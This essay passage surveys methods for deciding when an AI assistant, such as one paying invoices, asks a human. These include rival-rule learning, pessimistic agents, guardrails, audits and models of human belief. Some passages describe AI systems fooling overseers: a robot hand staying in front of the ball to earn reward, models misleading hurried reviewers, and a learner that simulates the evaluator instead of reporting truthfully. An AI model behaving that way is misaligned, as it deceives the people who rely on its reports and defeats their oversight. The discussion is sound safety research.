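Arbital suggests several tentative ways to look for a rival rule. In one, the system generates random cases that its rule would accept, and a second learner tries to tell them apart from the cases people approved. For the assistant, the random cases would be invoices in the usual format, under $5,000, with random account numbers. The second learner would quickly find that every invoice the owner approved had an account from a short list. This would alert the assistant to the account even though nobody had suggested that accounts matter.

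It would also bring up the dates, which are all in the past, and the faint pixels from the suppliers' software. A person would still have to say which differences matter, but that is fairly easy. If the owner saw a list of ten such differences, she would probably pick out the bank account at once.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications, so the hard part is getting it to act on that prediction. Current language models give this objection some support. They can explain invoice fraud and would very likely mention the new account if asked what was unusual. They are less likely to identify ambiguities that nobody has written about.

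### Learning several rules at once

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the search for rival rules into a training method called DivDis. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The method has two stages:

1. Train one network with several outputs, or "heads". Every head must label the training photographs correctly, but the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabeled photographs must be as close to statistically independent as possible. One head may then learn to recognize animals and another to recognize backgrounds.
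2. Find the unlabeled photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and ask a person to label a few. Keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The method uses independence rather than maximum disagreement because two heads can disagree about every new photograph and still depend on the same feature. If one head recognizes backgrounds, for example, another could reverse its answers on the new photographs. That second head would resemble the reversing rule for invoices. Independence favors rules that use a different feature over gerrymandered rules like these.

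Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy, while an ordinary group of separately trained networks reached 34.8 percent. The separate networks all tended to pick up the simplest feature, which also helps explain why groups of reward models share errors. DivDis also needed few labels, doing better with four than two other methods did with 128.

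Later tests by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, were less encouraging. The results depended heavily on the unlabeled examples. DivDis works best when the two features are unrelated in those examples, while a rival method works best when their usual pairing is reversed. The wrong mix lowered accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. Replacing the best choice of network and initial training with the second best lowered it by up to 20 points. Learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. A person's answers can't select the right rule if the system hasn't learned it.

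The assistant's unlabeled invoices therefore have to include some with changed accounts. Otherwise, format and ownership still coincide, and training doesn't make the heads disagree. The owner's mail might contain no such invoice until the first attempted theft, but other firms' invoices could provide some.

Stuart Armstrong calls the wider task concept extrapolation. In his AXRP interview, he describes pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system that has treated the expression and the word as one feature can learn to change the text and produce an unsmiling face labeled "happy", so that the two no longer match. At that point, Armstrong wants the system to generate several possible meanings of its reward, then either ask a person or act cautiously with respect to all of them.

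In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on a simple video game. During training, the reward coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the rewards equally well. The test levels have the coin in random places and give no reward information. Their system, ACE, used 50 test levels to identify both candidate goals, and could then show a person two pictures, one scoring highly on each goal. The person's choice between them provides one bit of information.

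| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

One answer made a large difference because the system asked the right question. However, the method is proprietary. The game also suits the method, because the game has two obvious candidate goals and a picture is enough to tell them apart.

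Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a grue-like difficulty. Someone who wants a large bank balance might want it only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and want a small balance after that. Continuing to want a large balance and switching to a small one are opposites, so there is no cautious compromise between them. Armstrong would ignore such flips unless something hints at them, because a real wish for a smaller balance would leave traces in what the person says and does. That seems right, but the owner's view of changed accounts left no trace in her 220 decisions, so a system has to look for traces in her purposes as well as in the log.

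### Acting only when every plausible rule permits it

An assistant with several possible rules could ask a person unless every sufficiently plausible rule permits the action, rather than average the rules. To decide which rules are plausible enough, it could list them from most to least probable and stop once their combined probability exceeds 90 percent. In the earlier example, the owner's rule had 62.5 percent, the format-and-amount rule 31.25 percent and the reversing rule 6.25 percent, so the list contains only the first two. Both permit payment to a supplier's own new account, so the assistant pays without asking. It asks about payment to a thief's account because the owner's rule forbids it.

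This is better than acting on the average, but the result depends on the cutoff. At 95 percent, the reversing rule is on the list too, so the assistant also asks about honest suppliers' new accounts. If the prior had made the format-and-amount rule ten times as probable as the owner's rule, that rule alone would cover 91 percent of the assistant's belief, and with a 90 percent cutoff the assistant would pay the thief without asking. Without any cutoff, the assistant would ask about every unjudged case, because half of all the complete rules that fit the record call for refusing it.

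*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealized agent of this type. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and considers the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose worst outcome among those models is best. It hands the decision to a human mentor if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst outcome of zero.

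Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its rate of asking falls toward zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and suppose it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

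1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model of the world. The number c is the prior of a doctored copy of that model, divided by w. In the copy, everything is the same until E happens, and then all reward stops forever.

The doctored copy is a gerrymandered hypothesis much like grue. It fits the evidence from before E exactly as well as the truth does, so that evidence can't make it less likely relative to the truth. This is usually a problem with such hypotheses, but here it makes the agent careful, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the copy seriously. The agent can therefore avoid a catastrophe that its designers never thought to describe.

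If w is 10 percent and c is 1 percent, the agent needs a β of 99.999 percent to be 99 percent safe from E. An agent that pessimistic will also avoid many harmless events that have never happened before, such as the first invoice in euros. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can run their agent except with very simple models of the world.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate system that blocks another agent's dangerous actions. Suppose ten theories fit the evidence and one of them is right. An action has a 0.1 percent risk of harm under nine of the theories and a 50 percent risk under the tenth. The average is about 5 percent, which might seem acceptable, but the true risk could be 50 percent. Only the highest estimate is certain to be at least as high as the true risk, so the method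 uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible given the evidence.

One experiment tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too large. When a guardrail used many theories, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With very few theories, explosions were frequent. With a number in between, the guardrail performed about as well as simply averaging the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guarantee also requires the true theory to have some prior weight, so the method can't help an assistant if none of its theories includes account ownership.

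A more recent proposal has the same limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers is unlikely to develop hidden goals, and that it could serve as a guardrail for other systems. The paper measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data. This standard leaves out honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and flagrant errors are often mistakes of this kind.

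A simpler approach is to ask whenever a case is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models an agent whose overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks therefore add up, and an agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The goal is to be nearly as safe as a mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. This method depends on how closeness is measured. If it is measured in pixels, a thief's copy of a supplier's invoice with only eight digits changed may count as closer to the original than an honest invoice with a new logo, which changes thousands of pixels.

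### Checking at random

Random audits avoid the problem of similarity, because they don't depend on what the learner considers familiar, plausible or uncertain. A person reviews a fixed share of decisions, including those the system was sure about. But if the share is small, audits are slow to find anything rare. Suppose a person reviews 1 decision in 1,000, and the assistant makes a particular type of error 200 times. The probability that the audit includes at least one of them is

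1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the error would have to occur about 3,000 times, or the person would have to review about 1 decision in 67. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes the error when she sees it. If she recognizes it half the time, the 18 percent falls to about 10.

*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of advertisers who don't want their ads to appear beside hate speech. If 1 web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier is right about 95 percent of pages of each type, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged.

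Audits are therefore best for common errors that each do little damage. The firm can use them to estimate how often an assistant pays for office supplies the owner didn't want. They offer little protection against a single payment that would bankrupt her, unless the firm reviews every payment above a certain size.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to look for a classifier's mistakes. Workers submitted web pages they thought the classifier would get wrong, and other people the researchers trusted judged the pages. Workers earned more for mistakes the classifier had made with more confidence, up to 50 cents for a page on which it was certain and wrong.

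The design took several attempts. Workers lost track of how they were doing when results took hours, so the researchers added immediate feedback from the classifier. Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers had to split the task in two to get the errors they wanted.

They compared the final version with a standard check, in which people review pages drawn evenly from every level of the classifier's confidence:

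| | Errors among pages in the standard check | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The severity of the errors that workers found is more impressive than their number. In a quarter of them, the classifier was completely confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas the standard check mostly found errors where the classifier was only narrowly wrong. The workers' errors also seemed to fall into coherent groups, so the workers had apparently discovered whole types of page that the classifier got wrong.

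*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* makes the search easier by giving workers a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and asking them to find counterexamples. This would suit the owner's firm. An accountant who read "the assistant pays anything in the usual format under $5,000" would quickly realize that a thief could copy the format, though she might never find an example by reading old invoices.

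This method comes closest to fixing the rule for when to ask, because it relies on other people's ideas of what could go wrong instead of the learner's. But those people still have to think of the case and know the right answer. For example, outsiders can agree that a page is hateful, but they can't say whether this owner would pay the bereaved family.

### What the question has to contain

Suppose one of these methods works and the assistant asks the owner. If she sees only a familiar supplier's name, the sum and an "Approve" button, she will probably still pay the thief, because nothing on the screen gives her a reason to object.

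*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) analyzes what a learner can conclude from feedback of this kind. In one of its examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some of the people watching on video thought it had succeeded when it was only between the camera and the ball. They rewarded it, which taught it to stay in front of the ball. The paper also cites work in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

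Their proposal is to model what the person believed had happened. They assume that a person values various features of an outcome and gives feedback according to the features they think are present:

feedback = sum over features of (how strongly the person believes the feature is present) × (how much they value it)

Suppose the owner values paying for completed work at 10 and sending money to a thief at −1,000. A supplier has done a job, and a thief sends the bill with his own account on it. The owner believes the account is the supplier's, so her feedback is 10, although the payment is really worth −990 to her. If a learner attaches the 10 to what actually happened, it will infer that she doesn't mind paying thieves. If it accounts for what she believed, it will correctly attach the 10 to "paying the supplier for work".

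That learner can't yet tell how she feels about thieves, because she has never given feedback while believing that one was involved. If it shows her one invoice with the thief's name clearly beside the account, she will answer −990, and it can work out the missing −1,000. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs people form about the cases they see span, in the sense of linear algebra, every combination of features that can occur.

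Nobody can write down exactly what a person believes, so Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could represent people's likely beliefs. This part of their paper is preliminary and has no experiments. Whether or not the proposal works, a question about a payment should state what has changed since the last payment, what the assistant has checked and what it hasn't. "This account is new, and nobody has phoned the supplier" would probably be enough to stop the owner from approving it.

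An assistant that has never considered account ownership won't know to write that sentence, which is a good reason to combine the question with a search for rival rules. If two rules disagree about a payment, the owner needs to see the feature that separates them. If the search finds no disagreement, the assistant could list every way the payment differs from earlier ones to the same supplier, though a long list is easy to skip.

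Asking the assistant whether anything is wrong is less reliable than it sounds. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system trained on a person's evaluations may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. Reporting what is true and reporting what the evaluator would conclude give the same answers until an invoice fools her. An assistant that learned to report what she would conclude will then tell her that everything looks normal.

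### How well people oversee

Even with the relevant facts in view, people aren't always good at correcting a machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

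The results depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who know the subject well seem to be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

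Since the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, today's systems would outperform people on more of the tasks. That makes the hotel-review result more likely for factual questions, such as whether an invoice is forged. It applies less well to questions of value. Whether a hotel review is fake doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but in the case of the bereaved family, the assistant is trying to predict the owner's considered answer. The pooled results also measure average performance, and a check that slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if it prevents a rare disaster.

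Relying on a machine may also make people worse at checking it. Krzysztof Budzyń and others (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found a precancerous growth about 28 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but the result fits Christiano's worry that people who stop reviewing forget how.

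Habit is a more immediate problem, and it changes the rule for asking. A question is useful only if the person would catch the error, so the assistant should ask when

P(flagrant error) × P(the person catches it) × cost of the error > cost of asking

In the example with a 1/11 chance of losing 1,000, asking the owner a question costs 5. If she catches 17 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands early in a session, asking saves about 15 on average. If she catches 5 percent, as they did after 50 or more prompts, asking saves about 4.5 and is no longer worthwhile. Each unnecessary question therefore reduces the value of later ones, because it makes her less likely to read them.

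The form of the question probably matters too. Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses an action instead of approving one, partly because a person may not recognize that a plan is dangerous, even if they would never have come up with it. The assistant could leave the account number blank and ask the owner to fill it in from her own records. She can't do that out of habit, and she would see that her number doesn't match the one on the invoice. This takes longer than pressing a button to approve, so it only makes sense for a few payments a month.

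A firm can also measure how well its checks work. It could occasionally include a fake invoice with a changed account among the questions the assistant asks the owner, block the payment, and count how many fakes she catches. If she catches only 1 in 20, the assistant should stop treating her approval as a safeguard and phone the supplier itself.
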